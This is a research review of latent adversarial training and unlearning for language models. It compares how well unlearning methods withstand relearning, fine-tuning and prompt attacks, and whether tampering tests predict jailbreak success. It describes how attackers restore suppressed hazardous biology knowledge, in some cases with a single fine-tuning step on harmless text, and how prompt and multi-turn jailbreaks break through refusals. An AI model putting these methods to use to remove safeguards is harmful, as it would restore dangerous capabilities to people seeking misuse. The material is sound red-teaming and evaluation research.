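Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on a "forget set" of unwanted text while keeping the loss low on a "retain set" of other text. The plainest form puts no limit on how far the loss can rise, and Yuan and colleagues warn that the model soon produces incoherent text. Sheshadri and colleagues used a gentler version that minimises $-\log(1-p)$ for each token in the forget set, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that token. The same term makes harmful replies less likely in refusal training.

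As in refusal training, the gradient shrinks as $p$, the probability of the text to be forgotten, approaches zero. Training therefore nearly stops once the model no longer shows the knowledge, even if the knowledge is still there. LAT's adversary restores the gradient by making the text likely again.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) acts on activations instead of outputs. The trainer picks a layer and a random direction $u$, then minimises

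$$\|h_\theta(x_f)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\|h_\theta(x_r)-h_0(x_r)\|^2$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the activations at that layer, $h_0$ is the original model's activations there, $x_f$ is forget text and $x_r$ is retain text. The first term pushes the activations on all forget text toward the same meaningless point, at a distance set by $c$. The second term keeps the activations on retain text close to those of the original model, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. In the version with LAT, the adversary perturbs the activations just before this layer, and only on forget text. It looks for the shift that makes the text most predictable, and the model is trained to push the activations toward the meaningless point despite that shift. Sheshadri and colleagues tried several combinations of layers before settling on this one.

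RMU can leave most of a network unchanged. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to Llama-3-8B, with and without LAT, and updated only layers 5, 6 and 7 of the model's 32. The other 29 layers kept their original weights, so any facts stored there remained, and unlearning could only stop the model from retrieving them.

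*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* describes this kind of unlearning as planting a backdoor, in which words from the forbidden subject trigger scrambled activations. On this view, relearning is easy because the attacker only has to break the link between the words and the scrambling. The paper proposes training with random perturbations, without an adversary. Casper and colleagues used random noise as a control in their first experiments, and it was sometimes competitive. Sheshadri and colleagues had no such control in their unlearning experiments, so any benefit they found could come from perturbation in general.

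### Recovering knowledge with prompts

Sheshadri and colleagues first tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books from Llama-2. They used Eldan and Russinovich's method, which trains a model on a rewritten text with generic details in place of the distinctive ones, and added a term that pushes the model away from the original text. They compared this modified method with and without LAT.

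Even without LAT, unlearning seemed to have removed most of the model's knowledge of the story. The model's familiarity score for questions in Spanish fell from 0.683 to 0.038 without LAT and to 0.012 with it. When the prompt included a summary of the books, the score fell from 0.575 to 0.116 without LAT and to 0.039 with it. Both of the further reductions from LAT are more than five times their standard errors. But LAT made no clear difference when the prompt included excerpts from the books, and it reduced MMLU accuracy from 0.456 to 0.439.

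A month later, Yuan and colleagues applied the same idea under the name latent adversarial unlearning. To show that unlearning needed strengthening, they first trained ten copies of Llama-3-8B to forget different subjects, such as the author J.K. Rowling, and then searched for strings of tokens that would bring the knowledge back. The strings recovered it on 55.2% of questions, even when the attacker had no access to the unlearned model and optimised them on the original one. This transfer suggests that unlearning had left the paths to the knowledge largely unchanged.

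Their defence perturbed a single layer and combined the method with gradient ascent and with negative preference optimisation, a more stable related technique that limits how far the model moves from the original. They report that unlearning became over 53.5% more effective, but knowledge of neighbouring subjects fell by up to 11.6%. The trained models also resisted the optimised strings better. Attackers who can change the weights are harder to defend against, because fine-tuning can alter every layer at once.

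### Two examples, twenty steps

Sheshadri and colleagues ran that harder test on Zephyr-7B using the WMDP benchmark, a set of four-option questions on biology and cybersecurity that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The forget sets were documents on these subjects, so the benchmark measured whether forgetting trained on documents carried over to multiple-choice questions.

For the relearning attack, they trained the model on the same two examples from the forget set for 20 steps, tested it after 5, 10 and 20 steps, and kept the highest score. The table shows accuracy after the attack, averaged over three training runs, with standard errors. The last two columns show LAT's advantage divided by the combined standard error of the two methods.

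| Unlearning method | Biology | Cybersecurity | LAT's lead, biology | LAT's lead, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model, no attack) | 0.625 | 0.432 | | |
| Gradient ascent | 0.630 ± 0.015 | 0.422 ± 0.009 | | |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 0.554 ± 0.038 | 0.400 ± 0.011 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| RMU | 0.503 ± 0.058 | 0.350 ± 0.012 | | |
| RMU with LAT | 0.430 ± 0.074 | 0.310 ± 0.020 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

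After gradient ascent alone, two passages were enough to restore the model's full biology score, so that method had evidently removed very little knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues call it "surprisingly easy" for all the unlearned models to relearn.

LAT did better in all four comparisons, but none of them is convincing alone. With three runs per method, two equally good methods would show a gap of at least 1.9 standard errors about 14% of the time. The agreement among the four comparisons strengthens the evidence somewhat, but they aren't fully independent. The biology and cybersecurity tests used the same base model and closely related training, so whatever favoured LAT on one could have favoured it on the other. LAT more likely than not lowered the scores in this setup, but three runs per method are too few to estimate precisely by how much.

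Sheshadri and colleagues summarise the result as a share of the gap between the unlearned model and the original. Relearning closed 74.7% of it on average without LAT and 59.9% with LAT. The calculation for one comparison is

$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\text{score after relearning}-\text{score after unlearning}}{\text{original score}-\text{score after unlearning}}$$

This share can fall even when the attack restores just as much. On cybersecurity, relearning raised the score by 0.066 both for RMU, from 0.284, and for RMU with LAT, from 0.244. The share closed was 45% without LAT and 35% with it, only because the LAT model started from a lower score. For gradient ascent on biology, the share also fell with LAT, even though relearning restored more. The score rose by 0.285 with LAT, from 0.269, and by 0.256 without it, from 0.374.

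In these two comparisons, LAT deepened the initial forgetting but didn't reduce the number of points that relearning restored. A defender still benefits from a lower score after the attack, but these figures don't show that a LAT model is harder to teach, as the percentages suggest. A developer might get the same benefit by training longer without an adversary. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to compare models that had forgotten equally well before the attack.

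Scores may also rise after relearning partly because the model regains test-taking shortcuts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. After relearning, RMU with LAT scored 43%, and RMU alone scored 50%. RMU disrupts the processing of biology text in general, so it may also stop a model from using such shortcuts, and brief fine-tuning may restore them before it restores the facts. The recovery after gradient ascent, to 55% and 63%, is too large for this particular shortcut to explain.

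Adding LAT to RMU lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on MMLU and 2.1 points on AGIEval, a collection of questions from human exams. Adding it to gradient ascent raised the AGIEval score from 0.302 to 0.321, still below the original model's 0.395. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that their results support, but do not confirm, the hypothesis that LAT removes the mechanisms behind unwanted behaviour. The relearning results are their paper's most direct test of that hypothesis, and they suggest that LAT suppresses these mechanisms rather than removing them.

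### Eight methods against eleven attacks

Che and colleagues tested LAT much more broadly in February 2025. They trained Llama-3-8B with eight unlearning methods on 1,600 passages of hazardous biology text and saved eight checkpoints from each run. They also included one model released by another group, for a total of 65.

Che and colleagues attacked each model in eleven ways. Five attacks used prompts: GCG, AutoPrompt, PAIR, a handwritten prompt, and BEAST, which searches for strings without using gradients. The other six were model tampering attacks, which alter activations or weights. Two of these perturbed the embeddings or a hidden layer, and one pruned the 15% of weights that seemed least important. The last three fine-tuned the model on either harmless text or biology papers, updating either every weight or only a small set of added ones. Che and colleagues built this collection partly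 to find out whether tampering can predict the success of unseen prompts, but it also gives the fairest comparison of LAT with other unlearning methods.

To rank the methods, they needed a measure that penalises both remaining knowledge and damage to the rest of the model. If $M$ is the original model and $M'$ the unlearned one, the unlearning score is

$$S=\frac{\big[W(M)-W(M')\big]-\big[U(M)-U(M')\big]}{W(M)-0.25}$$

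$W$ is accuracy on the biology questions, and 0.25 is the accuracy expected from guessing. $U$ measures usefulness, with half its weight on MT-Bench and a quarter each on MMLU and AGIEval. A score of 1 means the model can only guess about hazardous biology and has lost no usefulness. RMU lowered $W$ from 0.70 to 0.26 and $U$ by 0.06, so its score is $(0.44-0.06)/0.45=0.84$. RMU with LAT lowered $W$ by 0.38 and $U$ by 0.05, so its score is 0.73.

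The table shows the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score for each method. "Regained" is the share of the lost accuracy that the most successful tampering attack restored.

| Method | What it does to hazardous text | Biology, no attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Regained | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | – | 0.00 |
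| GradDiff | Raises the loss, like gradient ascent | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 93% | 0.17 |
| RMU | Sends activations to a random point | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 70% | 0.84 |
| RMU with LAT | The same, against an adversary | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 84% | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | Makes activations resemble noise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 88% | 0.78 |
| ELM | Teaches the model to write as if ignorant | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 102% | 0.95 |
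| RR (circuit breakers) | Turns activations at right angles | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 91% | 0.96 |
| TAR | Trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 19% | 0.09 |
| PB&J | Removes selected directions from activations | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 85% | 0.85 |

RMU with LAT did worse than RMU alone at every stage. It retained more of the knowledge it was meant to remove before any attack, answered more questions under the best prompt attack, and scored higher on that knowledge after tampering. Its general ability was about the same, slightly better on MMLU and MT-Bench and slightly worse on AGIEval.

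Only TAR resisted tampering, but it lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 0.78 to 0.12, which shows that the model had nearly stopped producing fluent text. For every method that kept the model useful, fine-tuning restored more than 30 percentage points of performance on the removed knowledge. Che and colleagues report that this took at most 16 steps and 128 examples. But an appendix lists four of the nine fine-tuning settings at 25 or 50 steps on 400 examples, so the strongest attacks on some methods may have taken more than 16 steps.

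In the shortest and most informative attack, Che and colleagues trained each model for a single step on 64 passages from biology papers without hazardous content. Accuracy on the hazardous questions rose by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One update on harmless text can't have taught the models that much about dangerous biology, so it must have undone something that kept them from using what they already knew.

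### Why the two studies disagree

Casper, Ewart and Hadfield-Menell worked on both papers, so the disagreement isn't between rival groups. The base models differed, and Zephyr may respond to LAT in ways that Llama-3 doesn't. The attacks differed even more. An attack with two examples and 20 steps may be weak enough to reveal a modest difference between methods. Using the most effective of six kinds of tampering, some with hundreds of examples, brings most models close to their original score regardless of their training.

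Tuning probably explains why LAT was already behind before any attack, which a stronger attack can't explain. Sheshadri and colleagues searched over layers and perturbation bounds, whereas Che and colleagues list the same settings for RMU with and without LAT, and list no perturbation bound. An adversary that brings back the forbidden text makes forgetting harder, so settings that suit plain RMU may be too weak for RMU with LAT. The LAT model's slightly higher MT-Bench score and weaker forgetting fit this explanation, because both would follow from training that changed the model less.

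The choice of checkpoint may have added to the difference. Che and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best unlearning score, which increases with forgetting before an attack but doesn't measure what happens afterwards. A different LAT checkpoint might have resisted tampering better but been somewhat less useful.

Chance could also account for much of the gap. Che and colleagues compare one checkpoint per method, without error bars. In Sheshadri and colleagues' biology results, the standard errors for RMU imply that single runs varied by about 0.10 without LAT and 0.13 with it. If Che and colleagues' models varied as much, a gap of 0.07 would be weak evidence of a real difference. Their attacks used more data and took the best of several attempts, so their results probably varied less.

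The studies differ mainly on whether LAT made the model forget more to begin with. They agree more closely on how much the attacks restored. Che and colleagues' best tampering attack raised the score by 0.31 for RMU and 0.32 for RMU with LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues' cybersecurity scores also rose by almost the same amount with or without LAT. Neither set of figures gives much reason to think that LAT made the removed knowledge harder to relearn.

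### Models that never learned the material

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues provided the comparison that earlier unlearning research had lacked. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, filtering out text related to biological threats for all but one baseline model. The simplest filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of the main training documents. In the last phase of training, another version of the filter sent those documents to a small classifier that restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

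O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with circuit breaking applied to the unfiltered model, with and without LAT. The earlier studies had combined LAT with RMU instead. The latent adversary perturbed six layers, from 5 to 30, and took four steps for each training step. They write that they chose circuit breaking because Che and colleagues had found it the most tamper-resistant method. Circuit breaking had the highest unlearning score in that benchmark, but it did worse than RMU after tampering (0.66 versus 0.57), so a stronger starting point for LAT may have been available.

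O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* found that versions with and without LAT performed comparably overall, though the LAT version tended to resist some prompt attacks better. Against latent perturbations, the LAT version also did better than filtering on multiple-choice questions, while filtering did better when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. To limit shortcuts, the researchers had removed multiple-choice questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. *Deep Ignorance* describes LAT's earlier improvements in tamper resistance as "modest". Casper co-led the study and was one of the senior researchers on Sheshadri and colleagues' paper.

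O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two GPUs. At the end, the filtered models still resisted the fine-tuning substantially, which the researchers put at more than ten times the resistance of existing defences applied after pretraining. They then repeated the fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of encyclopaedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, with or without LAT, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change.

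The WikiText result is the clearest sign that the LAT baseline had suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it. The LAT and filtered models could show equally little knowledge of the subject before the attack, and both were then trained on the same unrelated text. Only the LAT model, whose original training data had covered the subject, recovered the knowledge. The filtered models had to learn it from the attacker's data, so they improved slowly even when that data was about biological threats.

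Filtering doesn't make a model permanently safe. O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very many, and that someone who can run 100 steps can usually run more. They think good data may be the attacker's main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Their models were weaker than other open models of similar size and had no chat training, so the result may not hold at the scale of current systems.

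A filtered model can also use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. When the prompt included a paper's abstract, the filtered models answered hazardous questions about the paper well. Circuit breaking, with or without LAT, made the models fail even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining circuit breaking with filtering protected better across attacks than either alone, but an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text defeated every combination.

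Filtering requires pretraining again, so it comes too late for a developer with a finished model. It may also be unsuited to most of the failures in the earlier experiments. O'Brien and colleagues cite two other studies in which filtering out toxic or generally harmful text sometimes made models less robust to prompt attacks after safety training. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as complying with harmful requests, which require no special knowledge.

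## Whether latent attacks predict the success of unseen prompts

Developers can use latent perturbations to test a finished model as well as to train one, by altering its activations and measuring how easily it fails. This test could be useful even for a model whose weights stay secret. If models that withstand altered activations usually also withstand untried prompts, the test gives developers evidence about attacks they can't yet run.

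In his 2024 talk, Casper said he would test this hypothesis with Zora Che and others, using both latent and fine-tuning attacks. A year later, in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) said that LAT had helped but had not solved the problem as he had hoped. He had put that work aside and turned to testing.

The test he had announced used the 65 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B that Che and colleagues had studied to compare unlearning methods. None of those methods involved training on the five prompt attacks, so these attacks could represent unforeseen ones. The researchers scored each attack by how much it raised a model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions, then checked whether the success of the six tampering attacks predicted the success of the prompt attacks.

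The latent attack adds a perturbation of limited length at layer 5. The same perturbation has to work for every question, and it acts only on a fixed introductory sentence before the question. The embedding attack adds the same kind of perturbation before the first layer. Each attack took 600 forward and 600 backward passes to develop, while GCG took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes, so latent tests take less compute.

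### Do different attacks exploit the same weaknesses?

Che and colleagues used principal component analysis to measure how much the attacks have in common. This method finds a few combinations of attacks that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations explained 89% of the variation in attack success, which Casper takes as some evidence that the attacks exploit related mechanisms.

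However, unrelated attacks could produce a similar figure. The researchers say they centred the scores and weighted the models by their unlearning scores, but they don't mention putting the attacks on a common scale. Without that step, attacks with large effects count for more. Suppose eleven attacks are independent, and their scores have a standard deviation across models of 10 points for three attacks and 2 points for the other eight. The first three attacks then contribute $3\times100=300$ of the total variance of $300+8\times4=332$, so three components explain about 90% of it. In the real data, the first component mainly separated fine-tuning on biology papers, which had by far the largest effects, from all the other attacks.

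The correlations between pairs of attacks are more informative. Correlations among prompt attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.97, so a model that was vulnerable to one was usually vulnerable to the rest. Tampering attacks correlated less strongly with one another and with prompt attacks. Che and colleagues see this as an advantage, because tampering then reveals weaknesses that prompt tests miss. But the weaker correlation also makes tampering a less reliable guide to how a model will respond to prompts.

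### The best predictors were not the most cautious attacks

An evaluator might want a tampering test to predict which models do badly against new prompts. They might also want the tampering attack to be at least as strong as any prompt, so that the test's result is a safe overestimate. The table shows how each kind of tampering did on both criteria, using figures from a summary of Che and colleagues' results by the consultancy OwnYourAI. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

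| Tampering attack | Correlation with the best prompt attack | How often it was stronger than the prompt attacks | Average strength relative to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding perturbation | 0.58 | 54% | 0.99 |
| Latent perturbation | 0.66 | 72% | 2.94 |
| Pruning | 0.87 | 20% | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | 0.84 | 51% | 1.72 |
| Better of two fine-tuning attacks on biology papers | −0.16 | 98% | 8.12 |

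No attack was both as strong as the prompts and a good predictor of their success. Pruning was the best predictor but was usually much weaker than the prompts. The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks matched or exceeded the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, but its success on a model barely predicted how well prompts would work.

The correlation for latent perturbation fell in between, at 0.66. Knowing the latent result therefore reduces the typical error in predicting the best prompt attack's success by a quarter, since $\sqrt{1-0.66^2}=0.75$, while knowing the pruning result halves it. Latent perturbation was also weaker than the prompts in more than a quarter of cases, so a model that resists it may still fail against a prompt. Che and colleagues claim a conservative estimate only for fine-tuning, and the result for 64 of 65 models does not apply to latent attacks.

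Some of the correlation may come from mixing early and late checkpoints. An early checkpoint that has forgotten very little might score 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the original model, so no attack can restore much. If a later checkpoint scores 0.26, an attack could restore as much as 0.44. This difference alone would make the success of different attacks correlate across models. Weighting the models by unlearning score reduces the problem because early checkpoints then count for less. Comparing only the final checkpoints would remove most of it, but would leave just eight models.

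The prompt attacks were also fairly easy to outdo. For five of the eight unlearning methods, the strongest prompt attack raised the best checkpoint's score by only one or two points, which is close to the sampling error on a test of about a thousand questions. Small prompt gains can also inflate the last column of the table if it averages ratios. An attack that gains 10 points where prompts gain 1, and 4 points where prompts gain 8, would be 5.25 times as strong on average, even though it was weaker in one of the two cases.

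Fine-tuning, by contrast, overestimated the danger from prompts so much that it was hardly informative. For every method except TAR, the strongest tampering attack restored most of the lost accuracy, even where prompts restored almost none. An evaluator could have made much the same estimate without any attack by assuming that unlearning had no effect.

### Five exceptions in 65

The researchers had access to the five prompt attacks while designing the study, so the attacks were an imperfect substitute for unforeseen ones. For a stricter test, they used a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Only the co-authors linked to the institute knew how the attack worked.

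Tampering predicted the private attack's success less well. Pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text still correlated with it, but Che and colleagues do not report a clear correlation for embedding or latent perturbations. Fine-tuning on biology papers matched or exceeded the prompt attack on 60 of the 65 models, down from 64.

An early version of the paper says that fine-tuning "empirically upper bound[s]" the success of prompts. In mathematics, one exception refutes an upper bound. Evaluators might accept an estimate that nearly always holds, but they would need to know how often it fails. Five failures in 65 is a rate of 7.7%, and if the models were independent, the true rate could be as high as 15.5% at 95% confidence.

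The 65 checkpoints are not independent, because nearly all of them come from eight training runs, one for each method, and checkpoints from the same run tend to succeed or fail together. For an evaluator assessing a model trained by a new method, the relevant sample size is closer to eight than to 65. If all five exceptions came from one method, then one method in eight produced failures, and the true share of methods that do so could be as high as 47%. If the exceptions came from five different methods, most of the methods produced at least one. Che and colleagues acknowledge the dependence in a footnote, where they treat their p-values as descriptive only.

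The exceptions also came from only one new attack. People will invent many over a model's lifetime, and a safe overestimate has to exceed the best of them. Suppose that each new attack beat fine-tuning on 7.7% of models, independently of the others. After ten attacks, fine-tuning would beat all of them on only 45% of models. Real attacks often succeed on the same models, so that share would fall more slowly, but new attacks could never raise it.

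Tampering was also less predictive when the researchers changed the task. They tested the models on the institute's own evaluation of biological capabilities, where scores correlated at 0.64 with scores on the earlier questions. After removing the part of each new score that the old score could predict, they found that only pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text correlated more than weakly with the remainder. Che and colleagues conclude that tampering can help predict the effects of new attacks without helping to predict results on new tasks.

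### What tampering adds to prompt tests

Evaluators already test models with prompts, so they need to know whether tampering adds useful information. Che and colleagues used linear regression to predict how well the most successful prompt attack would work on a model from the results of a few other attacks. They held out all the models trained by one method at a time, to simulate encountering a model trained in an unfamiliar way. With three attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks as well as prompt attacks raised the prediction score from 0.77 to 0.82.

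The score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a prediction no better than guessing the average. Che and colleagues used the training models' average for this baseline, since an evaluator would not know the new models' average. This makes high scores easier to reach. Suppose the new models have a variance of 4 and their average differs from the training average by 3. A prediction with a mean squared error of 3 would score $1-3/4=0.25$ against their own average, but $1-3/(4+3^2)=0.77$ against the training average.

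The improvement from 0.77 to 0.82 could also come from searching over more sets of predictors. The researchers compared the best set of prompt attacks with the best set of any attacks. With one of the six prompt attacks held out, there are 10 ways to choose three of the remaining prompt attacks, but 165 ways to choose three when tampering attacks are included. The 165 include the 10, so the best score cannot fall and will probably rise a little by luck.

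Che and colleagues also point out that their five most accurate sets of three attacks all include a tampering attack. But 200 of the 220 possible sets do, so five sets picked at random would all include one about 62% of the time. Two of the five most accurate sets include embedding perturbation, and none includes latent perturbation.

The researchers think the experiment probably understates the value of tampering results. The two strongest prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, correlate at 0.88, so when one was held out, the other was usually available to predict it. A truly new attack might not correlate so closely with any known one. This is a fair point, but the experiment can't show how much tampering results would help in that case. They did not consistently help when the aim was to predict prompt attacks in general instead of the most successful one.

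### Nine chat models and a multi-turn attack

The biology models had lost access to knowledge, whereas a jailbreak has to get past a refusal. Che and colleagues therefore repeated the study with nine existing chat models based on Llama-3-8B. These included Sheshadri and colleagues' LAT model, a control with refusal training but no LAT, models trained with circuit breakers and DERTA, and an "uncensored" model trained to comply with everything.

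Three components now explained 96% of the variation, but tampering and prompt attacks showed no clear correlation. The researchers attribute this to the small number of models, and nine are indeed too few to rule out a correlation. With nine models, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a true correlation of 0.66, like that of latent perturbation in the biology study, would go undetected about half the time.

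Fine-tuning on examples of compliance matched or exceeded the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of the nine models. The exception was the uncensored model, which had little refusal left for an attack to remove.

Che and colleagues then tried Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. They report that the success of tampering, which used a single turn, correlated well with the success of Cascade. This is the most encouraging evidence that tampering can help predict the success of unfamiliar attacks, since people had broken LAT and the other defences mainly through conversations. However, the correlation is based on the same nine models. The uncensored model could account for part of it, because that model already complied with most requests, so no attack could raise its score much.

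Even fine-tuning did not generally succeed more often than Cascade, the strongest attack in the jailbreak study, although fine-tuning gave the attacker access to the model's weights and Cascade did not. A developer who treated fine-tuning's success rate as an upper bound would therefore have underestimated the danger from conversational attacks.

### When the training resembles the test

Another problem arises if developers test a model with latent perturbations after training it against them. Among models trained in other ways, latent vulnerability may predict vulnerability to prompts because both reflect some general weakness. LAT reduces latent vulnerability directly, but may not reduce the general weakness by as much. The test would then make the model look more robust to prompts than it is.

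The toy model from the first section would pass any latent test within its training bound, but would still comply when a prompt shifts its state well beyond that bound. A model that had learned to enlarge all its activations would also pass, but would be no safer.

Only eight of the 65 biology models were trained with LAT, so latent attacks could fail to predict the success of unseen prompts on those eight even if the two were correlated across the whole set. The published averages don't show whether this happened. The summary in LLM GAT, the researchers' collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives each method's result under the strongest tampering attack but doesn't list the latent attack separately. Che and colleagues held out the LAT models in one round of cross-validation, but they averaged the results over all the methods.

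The collection also includes results for each of the 64 models the researchers trained, so one could check the latent test directly by fitting the relation between latent and prompt attacks on the 56 models without LAT. If prompts work better on the LAT models than that relation predicts, the latent test overstates the robustness of models trained with LAT. Because the eight LAT models come from a single run, the check would be more convincing with several separately trained ones.

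TAR trains a model to withstand simulated fine-tuning attacks. On its best checkpoint, the strongest tampering attack beat the strongest prompt attack by only 7 points, compared with 23 to 40 points for the other seven methods. That gap is what made fine-tuning attacks a cautious estimate of how well prompts would succeed, and training against them removed most of it. TAR is an extreme case, though, because it also left the model barely fluent.

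A separate way to check a latent attack is to compare the activations it produces with those of real jailbreaks. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) does this for a defence that trains on simulated jailbreak activations. For each of six families of attack, including GCG, PAIR and TAP, it finds the ten directions in which the activations of real attacks vary most. These form the columns of a matrix $B_a$, and the measure for a simulated activation $h$ is the share of its squared length that lies along them:

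$$\frac{\|B_a^\top h\|^2}{\|h\|^2}$$

In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector's share would average only 0.24%, so a high share suggests that the simulation resembles the real attack. But $h$ and $-h$ always get the same score, although one might lead the model to comply and the other to refuse. The paper presents the measure as an aid to interpretation, not as proof of causation. The measure also requires examples of the real attack, so it can't be used directly on unforeseen jailbreaks. Evaluators could still build simulations without using one known family of attacks, then use the measure to check whether the simulations cover that family.

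### Latent attacks as evidence of safety

Che and colleagues justify tampering tests with the same engineering analogy that Casper used for LAT. Testers may miss some failures when they use only prompts, so prompt tests give only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. The researchers therefore propose testing models under attacks that go beyond prompts.

For a building, the heavier load includes the lighter one. A floor that holds five tonnes will also hold one. The same reasoning works for a latent attack only if it can reach every state that a prompt can produce. Let $P$ be the set of activations that prompts can produce and $L$ the set within reach of the latent attack. Then

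$$P\subseteq L\quad\Rightarrow\quad\max_{h\in L}\text{harm}(h)\ \ge\ \max_{h\in P}\text{harm}(h)$$

The conclusion also requires the evaluator to find the maximum over $L$, or come close to it, which gradient search doesn't guarantee. In the biology experiments, latent perturbations were weaker than prompts in more than a quarter of cases, so one of these requirements must often have failed. This is unsurprising, since the perturbation acted only on the introductory sentence and had to be the same for every question, while a prompt attack could change the text elsewhere.

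Developers can present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. Casper argues that robustness to fine-tuning on a few examples could be the basis of a safety case for models whose weights stay private. He reasons that when a model has a harmful capability, even one behind an unknown trigger, fine-tuning has brought it out at least as well as any other method. If fine-tuning can't make a model dangerous, then prompts shouldn't be able to either. For models with public weights, he claims only that the same evidence could show that a new model is probably no worse than existing alternatives.

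Hardly any current model could pass this test. According to Casper, the best resistance lasts for dozens of fine-tuning examples. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood far more, but a chat model that has a harmful capability and merely refuses to use it would almost certainly fail. The test is therefore better suited to developers who claim that a model lacks a capability than to those who claim that it will not use one.

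*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, similarly distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an "inability" case, tests show that the model can't do the harmful task. In a "red teamed" case, the model can do it, and the developers argue that their defences make the model hard enough to misuse. The paper mentions LAT for use in training, not in testing.

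The DeepMind researchers also recommend giving red teams extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences and looser thresholds for blocking a request, because real attackers may put in more effort. Access to the model's activations would be a larger advantage of the same kind. But the researchers note that more research is needed to relate the difficulty of an attack in testing to overall risk. Latent attacks make this harder because, although a red team can report that a jailbreak took 17 minutes, nobody knows how much effort by a real attacker corresponds to a perturbation of length 2.

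Researchers in this literature have so far only proposed using latent attacks in safety cases. Casper's talk includes no example of a developer relying on them. The UK AI Security Institute recommends tampering tests in its summary of Che and colleagues' paper, but reports no decision about a deployed model that depended on one. Che and colleagues caution that they studied only versions of Llama-3-8B and that it is not yet clear how to turn evaluation results into recommendations for action.

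*TamperBench* (2026) provides a standard set of tampering attacks, including latent perturbations applied while a model runs, to measure how well open-weight models resist tampering. Researchers could add prompt attacks to test whether the correlations found on Llama-3-8B hold for other models.
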